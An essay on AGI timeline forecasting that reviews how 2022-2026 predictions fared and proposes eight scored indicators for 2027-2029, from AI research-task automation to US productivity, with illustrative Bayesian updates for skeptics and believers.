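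By August the team preferred to extrapolate the coding speed-up itself. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the model assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

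The estimate of the current speed-up is the weak point of this calculation. A later METR study found a speed-up factor between 1.04 and 1.2, while answers to an April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's employees probably overestimate. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, the same calculation gives about 45 months, or the spring of 2030. The team now gives most weight to the speed-up, which it had the most trouble grading, so a list that uses it would first need a way to measure it that both camps accept.

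### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five fields. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the tasks' status on August 13.

| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
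| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a visual novel as good as the trashiest ones that sell | Probably done | Make a text game as good as one of Cotra's favorites | Not yet |
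| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The prediction about the journal paper is ambiguous because AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

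Suppose the party, the video and the paper are still open to argument at the end of the year, and the other seven questions stay as they were. Each of the seven adds 0.04 to the total. Each of the other three adds 0.04 if it resolves the way Cotra expected and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because there are only ten questions, the three vague ones could move Cotra's Brier score from 0.04, which is excellent, to 0.22, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

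Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The tally supports this only because of its timing. A well-calibrated forecaster should see about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones done by December, and the tally was already close to that in August, with more than four months to go. Cotra did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme events in response.

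### What became of the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the two sides failed to persuade each other, also included many short-term questions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The 169 participants had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average chance they gave to the results that AI later achieved.

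| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, so both groups were close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did better on all four questions, but the questions are closely related, so they provide less evidence than four independent questions would.

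Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about carbon removal. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Shortening every forecast because of the AI results would therefore be an overcorrection.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend. A list should therefore score both rules alongside the camps' forecasts. If believers can't beat the extended trend, their theory of why AI is accelerating has not improved their forecasts so far.

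The institute had hoped to learn whose long-run judgment to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. That finding is about risk, not timelines, and more questions will be settled in 2030. For now, a better Brier score does not show that a camp is right about the 2030s. Near-term results are evidence about the 2030s only through the conditional forecasts that each camp filed beforehand.

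### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The most recent survey to ask about AGI dates ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

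According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates put the typical panelist among the skeptics.

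The panel also forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, so the median expert was in effect predicting a return to METR's pre-2024 trend.

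Such surprises changed the panelists' views only slightly. Panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

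One panelist's review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), suggests a larger error. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was already higher than most of the panel expected. The worst miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, and Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026.

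Todd picked which forecasts to review, and has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. But he also credits most of the forecasters with correctly expecting no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Believers can point to the abilities that came early and skeptics to the economy that has hardly changed, as both could before the survey.

### Who changed their minds, and on what evidence

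The best-known reversal was about coding agents. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the new ones, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that tens of thousands of other programmers reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5. Karpathy had not named a test in advance, and his reversal was about coding rather than when AGI would arrive.

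Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI, also came to expect AGI about a year sooner. Five developments supported the change, including useful agents, booming revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. AI's continued trouble with messy real-world tasks counted against it. Wiblin made this list after the events, but also said in advance how two kinds of future result would count. First, Wiblin would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics, so further results there would matter little. Wiblin said this in July, before the Navier–Stokes solution, and so can consistently give that result little weight. Second, a profit at any of the real shops that AI agents now run would be "a really big update". At the time, one of them, a café in Stockholm, had spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months.

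In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than the fast case required.

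In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville made the testable claim that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew it in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) after AI programs took five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament.

François Chollet is the clearest case of someone naming a test in advance. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to show whether AI can work out a new rule from a few examples. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier models could not. He denied that it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles,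 and predicted that it would score under 30% on the next version of the test. He conceded the ability the test measured and tied his remaining objection to a new prediction, much as Lakatos would have wanted.

Most of the others changed their views because of general impressions, or because of measurements they had not decided beforehand how to interpret. An impression can still be good evidence when it comes from an expert who has used the tool, but nobody can score it, and it is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the expert. For instance, few skeptics will change their minds because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now thinks AGI may be two to three years away instead of three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).

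Impressions of AI also fluctuate more than its rate of progress. Wiblin recalls that the public treated GPT-5 as a flop in 2025, although it was exactly on trend, and that opinion reversed within months. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, kept rising at the faster rate it had followed since September 2024. Someone who had committed to reading such an index every quarter would probably have changed their mind less often.

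### Who should keep the list

The *AI 2027* team shows that a camp can grade its own forecasts honestly, but its critics still have to trust its choice of averages. It is better for several groups to share the scoring. The AI Futures Project, the AI Digest and Epoch AI jointly scored a survey of forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, though a list for both camps would also need a skeptical partner.

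AI could do part of the job. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a dashboard on which AI models continuously forecast catastrophic risks. A similar forecast could give a timelines list a third opinion, from neither camp. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names conditional forecasts, the kind an indicator list most needs, as an open problem for AI.

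AI is less suitable as a judge. Cotra had two models, Fable and Sol, help with the scoring. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The companies that make these models also have an interest in the results.

The keeper should probably be a research institute that has funding for the list's whole life and no forecast of its own on the list. Each camp appoints one reader, who can demand a written reason for any decision but cannot veto it. The keeper publishes every change with its date, including corrections of its own mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute set a good example when a critic writing as titotal found an error in how it had framed one of the panel's questions. The institute talked to the critic and corrected both its report and its announcement, according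 to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

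## A sample list for 2027 to 2029

The eight indicators here cover AI research, ordinary office work, laboratory science, software and the US economy. In the fast scenario, strong AGI exists by the end of 2035. As in the earlier examples, skeptics initially give this scenario a 5% probability and believers give it 60%. All the probabilities are the author's illustrations, and neither camp has supplied or approved them.

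These terms apply to every entry. "Leading AI companies" means Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A panel with one member from each camp and a neutral chair settles disputes and picks the testers. Testers have three months after a deadline to publish, unless the entry sets another date. If nobody runs a test or publishes a figure in time, the indicator is void and neither camp updates.

### Inside the AI companies

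OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

> Indicator 1: By March 31, 2028, a leading AI company publicly reports that in the fourth quarter of 2027 its agents completed, without human intervention, at least 80% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company gives each type of task the same weight as in October 2026 and counts uncertain outcomes as failures.

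The weights matter because agents do some tasks far better than others. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A company that gave its agents equal numbers of these two tasks would report 52% overall. If three out of four tasks were monitoring, it would report 66% with the same agents. The list needs the rule on uncertain outcomes because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, left such outcomes out of its success rates. It also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

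If the odds of success keep growing as they did from March to October, the share will pass 80% in about September 2027. Two readings are weak evidence for a trend, but both camps should expect the share to pass 80%, so this indicator alone does little to show which camp is right. It is on the list because the camps disagree about what happens to the pace of progress as the share rises.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can measure that pace. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169. That was above the trend, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) cautioned in *The Epoch Brief* that it was "just one data point".

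> Indicator 2: The highest score of any publicly released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by at least 42 points between December 31, 2026, and December 31, 2028. Epoch AI calculates both scores with the version of the index in use on March 31, 2029.

A rise of 42 points in two years would be one and a half times the trend. The starting and ending scores have to come from the same version because Epoch AI revises old scores. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and had been revised to 169 by November, a difference of more than a fifth of a year's progress.

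The evidence on whether progress has already sped up is mixed. METR investigated Anthropic's research with unusual access and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an internal version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But IFP, an American think tank, points out that Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz argues that progress in the public models alone could look like a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

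A doubling of overall AI progress would imply that researchers had sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that two to three, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough final figure is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, more than the tenfold that a commenter on Newman's essay had thought unlikely by January 2027.

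Cotra's point about easy ideas is also why the indicator covers two years. Under Amdahl's law, AI's contribution stops growing once it has taken over the engineering, so a faster pace should fade as good ideas become harder to find, whereas in the explosion model the faster pace should not fade.

The third indicator tests the expanding pie model, in which people keep moving into work that AI cannot yet do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a small example. If AI learned to write better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff do, the hosts would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation.

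> Indicator 3: By March 31, 2027, outside evaluators publish a list of the kinds of work AI researchers do. In the fourth quarter of 2028, at least 200 randomly chosen researchers at two or more leading AI companies log their work for two weeks. They spend at least 30% of their logged hours on kinds of work that are not on the list and that their company's best AI fails at in spot checks.

A "yes" here counts against the fast scenario. Nobody has a current measurement, and the closest figures are in OpenAI's September report, which sorted the output of the company's agents by research phase. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of it.

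The indicator uses logs and spot checks because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's randomized trial of AI coding tools, developers believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower (Quartz, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and thought it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

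### Errands, new jobs and slow experiments

> Indicator 4: By December 31, 2029, an AI agent that the public can buy books the right trip in at least 97 of 100 attempts. Testers randomly select requests from real travelers, and the agent uses ordinary airline and hotel websites. Each attempt costs at most $20, excluding tickets and rooms. People may help only by completing checks meant to block bots.

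An agent that gets 99% of bookings right would pass this test about 98% of the time, and one that gets 90% right would pass less than 1% of the time.

Nobody has run this test. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs into the newsletter service Substack. One agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho gave even odds that an agent would complete the whole task by mid-2028.

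Ho also cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to work by looking at a screen. If that gap still held, the 12-hour horizon of March 2026 would be 7 to 18 minutes for screen-based work. But the shorter horizons were doubling about twice a year, roughly as fast as the headline ones.

> Indicator 5: By December 31, 2028, a single AI agent on public sale tries 20 office jobs at 20 firms. For each job, it receives the documents a new employee would get and ten worked examples. After 20 working days, supervisors who do not know who did the work rate the agent at least as highly as a newly hired person in 15 of the 20 jobs.

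Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work come closest to measuring this indicator. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models by the standards they apply to staff, and the two best models averaged 65%. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two that lead the capabilities index, and none met the standard for an employee.

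Unfamiliar company code is also still difficult for AI. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on private code from real businesses, each with its own rules and habits. The best agent solved 38.8% of the tasks, though there were only ten. Neither test lets an agent learn a job over several weeks, the ability the camps disagree about.

> Indicator 6: By June 30, 2028, ten pairs of laboratory teams start work on ten problems in biology or materials science. In each pair, AI chooses one team's experiments and experienced scientists choose the other's. Every round of experiments takes at least three weeks. By December 31, 2029, the AI-directed team has reached the agreed target first in at least seven pairs.

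The long rounds limit each team to about 26 in 18 months, so AI cannot win by running thousands of quick trials. If AI were only as good as the scientists, it would win seven or more contests, and so pass, 17% of the time. If it won four out of five contests on average, it would pass 88% of the time.

AI already does well on parts of this work. IFP cites research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about fixing laboratory protocols. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how agents handle everyday laboratory science. Choosing the next experiment after a month of ambiguous results is a different skill, and nobody has tested it in a contest like this one. Twenty laboratory teams would be expensive, so a sponsor has to commit the money before the camps sign.

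### Software and the economy

Programmers use AI more than most workers do, so software is a good place to check whether faster work leads to more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Code-completion tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports, and app downloads did not rise to match.

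> Indicator 7: By June 30, 2029, a study applying Demirer and colleagues' method to 2028 data finds that AI raises the number of software releases by at least 100%. The indicator is void if fewer than 5,000 developers who work without AI remain for comparison.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links, the steps that people still do at human speed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity and equal weights, a standard formula for output is

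output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI's effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. Believers can reply that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 and that software may come out months after someone writes the code. Quartz lists this delay among the study's limits, along with its lack of data on companies' internal software. Data from 2028 would largely settle the question of delay.

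> Indicator 8: Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grows by an average of at least 3.5% a year from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2029, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the final quarter.

The bureau reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Three years at that rate would raise output per hour by 6.4%, but the indicator requires 10.9%.

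### What each result would do alone

The next table gives each camp's illustrative chance of a "yes" in both scenarios, and its probability of the fast scenario after each result.

| Indicator | Skeptics' chance of "yes", fast / slow | Believers' chance of "yes", fast / slow | Skeptics after "yes" / "no" | Believers after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tasks done unaided | 90% / 65% | 90% / 75% | 7% / 1.5% | 64% / 38% |
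| 2. Faster progress on the index | 65% / 15% | 65% / 25% | 19% / 2% | 80% / 41% |
| 3. New work for researchers | 30% / 75% | 25% / 60% | 2% / 13% | 38% / 74% |
| 4. Booking a trip | 65% / 25% | 70% / 40% | 12% / 2% | 72% / 43% |
| 5. Learning new jobs | 55% / 10% | 60% / 20% | 22% / 3% | 82% / 43% |
| 6. Slow experiments | 40% / 10% | 50% / 20% | 17% / 3% | 79% / 48% |
| 7. Software released | 60% / 20% | 55% / 30% | 14% / 3% | 73% / 49% |
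| 8. Productivity | 25% / 4% | 25% / 8% | 25% / 4% | 82% / 55% |

Believers would lower their estimate to below 45% if AI failed to speed up progress, book trips reliably or learn new jobs. A low share of research tasks would lower it even further, but both camps think that result is unlikely. Slow productivity growth would barely change believers' estimate because they expect AI to transform a few companies first. The productivity entry is mainly for skeptics, who would raise their estimate from 5% to 25% if growth reached 3.5%.

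The *AI 2027* team signed a statement that failure at booking a trip in 2029 would not surprise them much. This fits the believers' 70% for that task in the fast scenario, though the figure may look low.

### Figures that depend on the companies

The share of research tasks and the researchers' logs depend entirely on AI companies. The software indicator partly depends on them, because Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub records with data on each developer's use of AI tools. Outsiders can check the other five indicators without a company's permission, although the capabilities index covers only public models.

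METR's work at Anthropic shows the reach and limits of an outside check. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to report that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but cannot assess it.

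An indicator needs much less disclosure than a full assessment. For the research tasks, an evaluator could draw 300 tasks at random from a company's records, regrade them and re-estimate how long a person would need. With a sample that size, a measured share of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The company would have to agree beforehand not to redact that single percentage, which would reveal little to competitors. For the researchers' logs, the evaluator would also need to choose the participants and try some of the logged tasks on the company's best AI.

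A company could still refuse, or stop reporting when the figures became awkward. OpenAI says it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI, and IFP wants Congress to legislate for transparency and protect whistleblowers. Until such a law exists, the camps should get written commitments from at least two companies before they sign.

### Two invented outcomes

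In the narrow outcome, AI does 80% of the research tasks unaided, but progress on the index does not speed up and researchers keep finding new work that AI cannot do. AI also fails the tests of booking, new jobs and slow experiments, and neither software releases nor productivity reaches its threshold.

In the broad outcome, AI does the research tasks, progress speeds up, and researchers find little new work that AI cannot do. AI books trips reliably and learns new jobs, and the number of software releases doubles. But AI loses the laboratory contest, and productivity growth stays below 3.5%.

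To avoid double-counting, each camp gives one forecast for each group of related results. The percentages in the first four rows show how likely each camp thinks a group's results are in the fast and slow scenarios.

| Group | Narrow, skeptics | Narrow, believers | Broad, skeptics | Broad, believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (1, 2, 3) | 14% / 44% | 11% / 38% | 50% / 8% | 52% / 16% |
| Errands and new jobs (4, 5) | 28% / 73% | 24% / 56% | 48% / 8% | 54% / 16% |
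| Slow experiments (6) | 60% / 90% | 50% / 80% | 60% / 90% | 50% / 80% |
| Software and economy (7, 8) | 37% / 79% | 40% / 67% | 38% / 17% | 35% / 25% |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 0.04 | 0.05 | 56 | 9.6 |
| Final chance of the fast scenario | 0.2% | 6% | 75% | 94% |
| Final chance if all eight ratios are multiplied | 0.07% | 3% | 95% | 98% |

In the broad outcome, the skeptics' four ratios are 50/8, 48/8, 60/90 and 38/17, which multiply to about 56. Their starting odds of 1 to 19 become about 2.9 to 1, a probability of 75%. Treating all eight indicators as independent would have raised that to 95%, so most of their remaining doubt comes from the allowance for correlation.

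The believers' 6% in the narrow outcome is probably too low, because the four groups are also related to one another. If the fast scenario starts late, say in 2031, AI could fail nearly every test by 2029 for that one reason. Suppose half of the believers' fast futures start late, and the narrow results in the four groups have chances of 18%, 40%, 80% and 62% in those futures, compared with 4%, 8%, 20% and 18% in the futures that start early. The averages match the table, but the chance of all four together rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. Believers then end at 19%, nearly all of it on a fast scenario that starts late.

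Either way, believers would lose most of their confidence after the narrow outcome, and skeptics would think the fast scenario more likely than not after the broad one.

### Where the list is weakest

The researchers' logs are the weakest indicator. They require access that no company has promised, and the result depends on what counts as a new kind of work. If the list from 2027 includes "choosing experiments", one evaluator might call "choosing experiments for a thousand agents" new and another might not. A company might also dismiss researchers who had run out of useful work, so the remaining logs would come mostly from those who still had some. Removing the indicator would leave skeptics at 68% instead of 75% after the broad outcome. It would leave believers at 11% instead of 6% after the narrow outcome, without the adjustment for a late start. The list would still be usable, but it would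 lose its only entry on which a "yes" favors the slow scenario.

Skeptics have a strong objection to how the list defines the fast scenario. In the broad outcome, AI learns office jobs while productivity growth stays below 3.5%. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, yet the calculation moves skeptics to 75% on the fast scenario. The calculation is right for forecasting whether strong AGI will exist by 2035, but wrong for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. Both camps should therefore file a second set of forecasts about the economy, in which software releases and productivity would probably count for much more and the capabilities index for less.

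Believers can object that most of the results would come too late. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation from Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, and only the research-task indicator has a deadline before the end of 2028. Checking the index at the end of 2027 would help. If the best score had risen by 21 points that year, it would be on course to meet the two-year threshold. But Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by five points, so the result could depend on whether a company released its next model in December or January.
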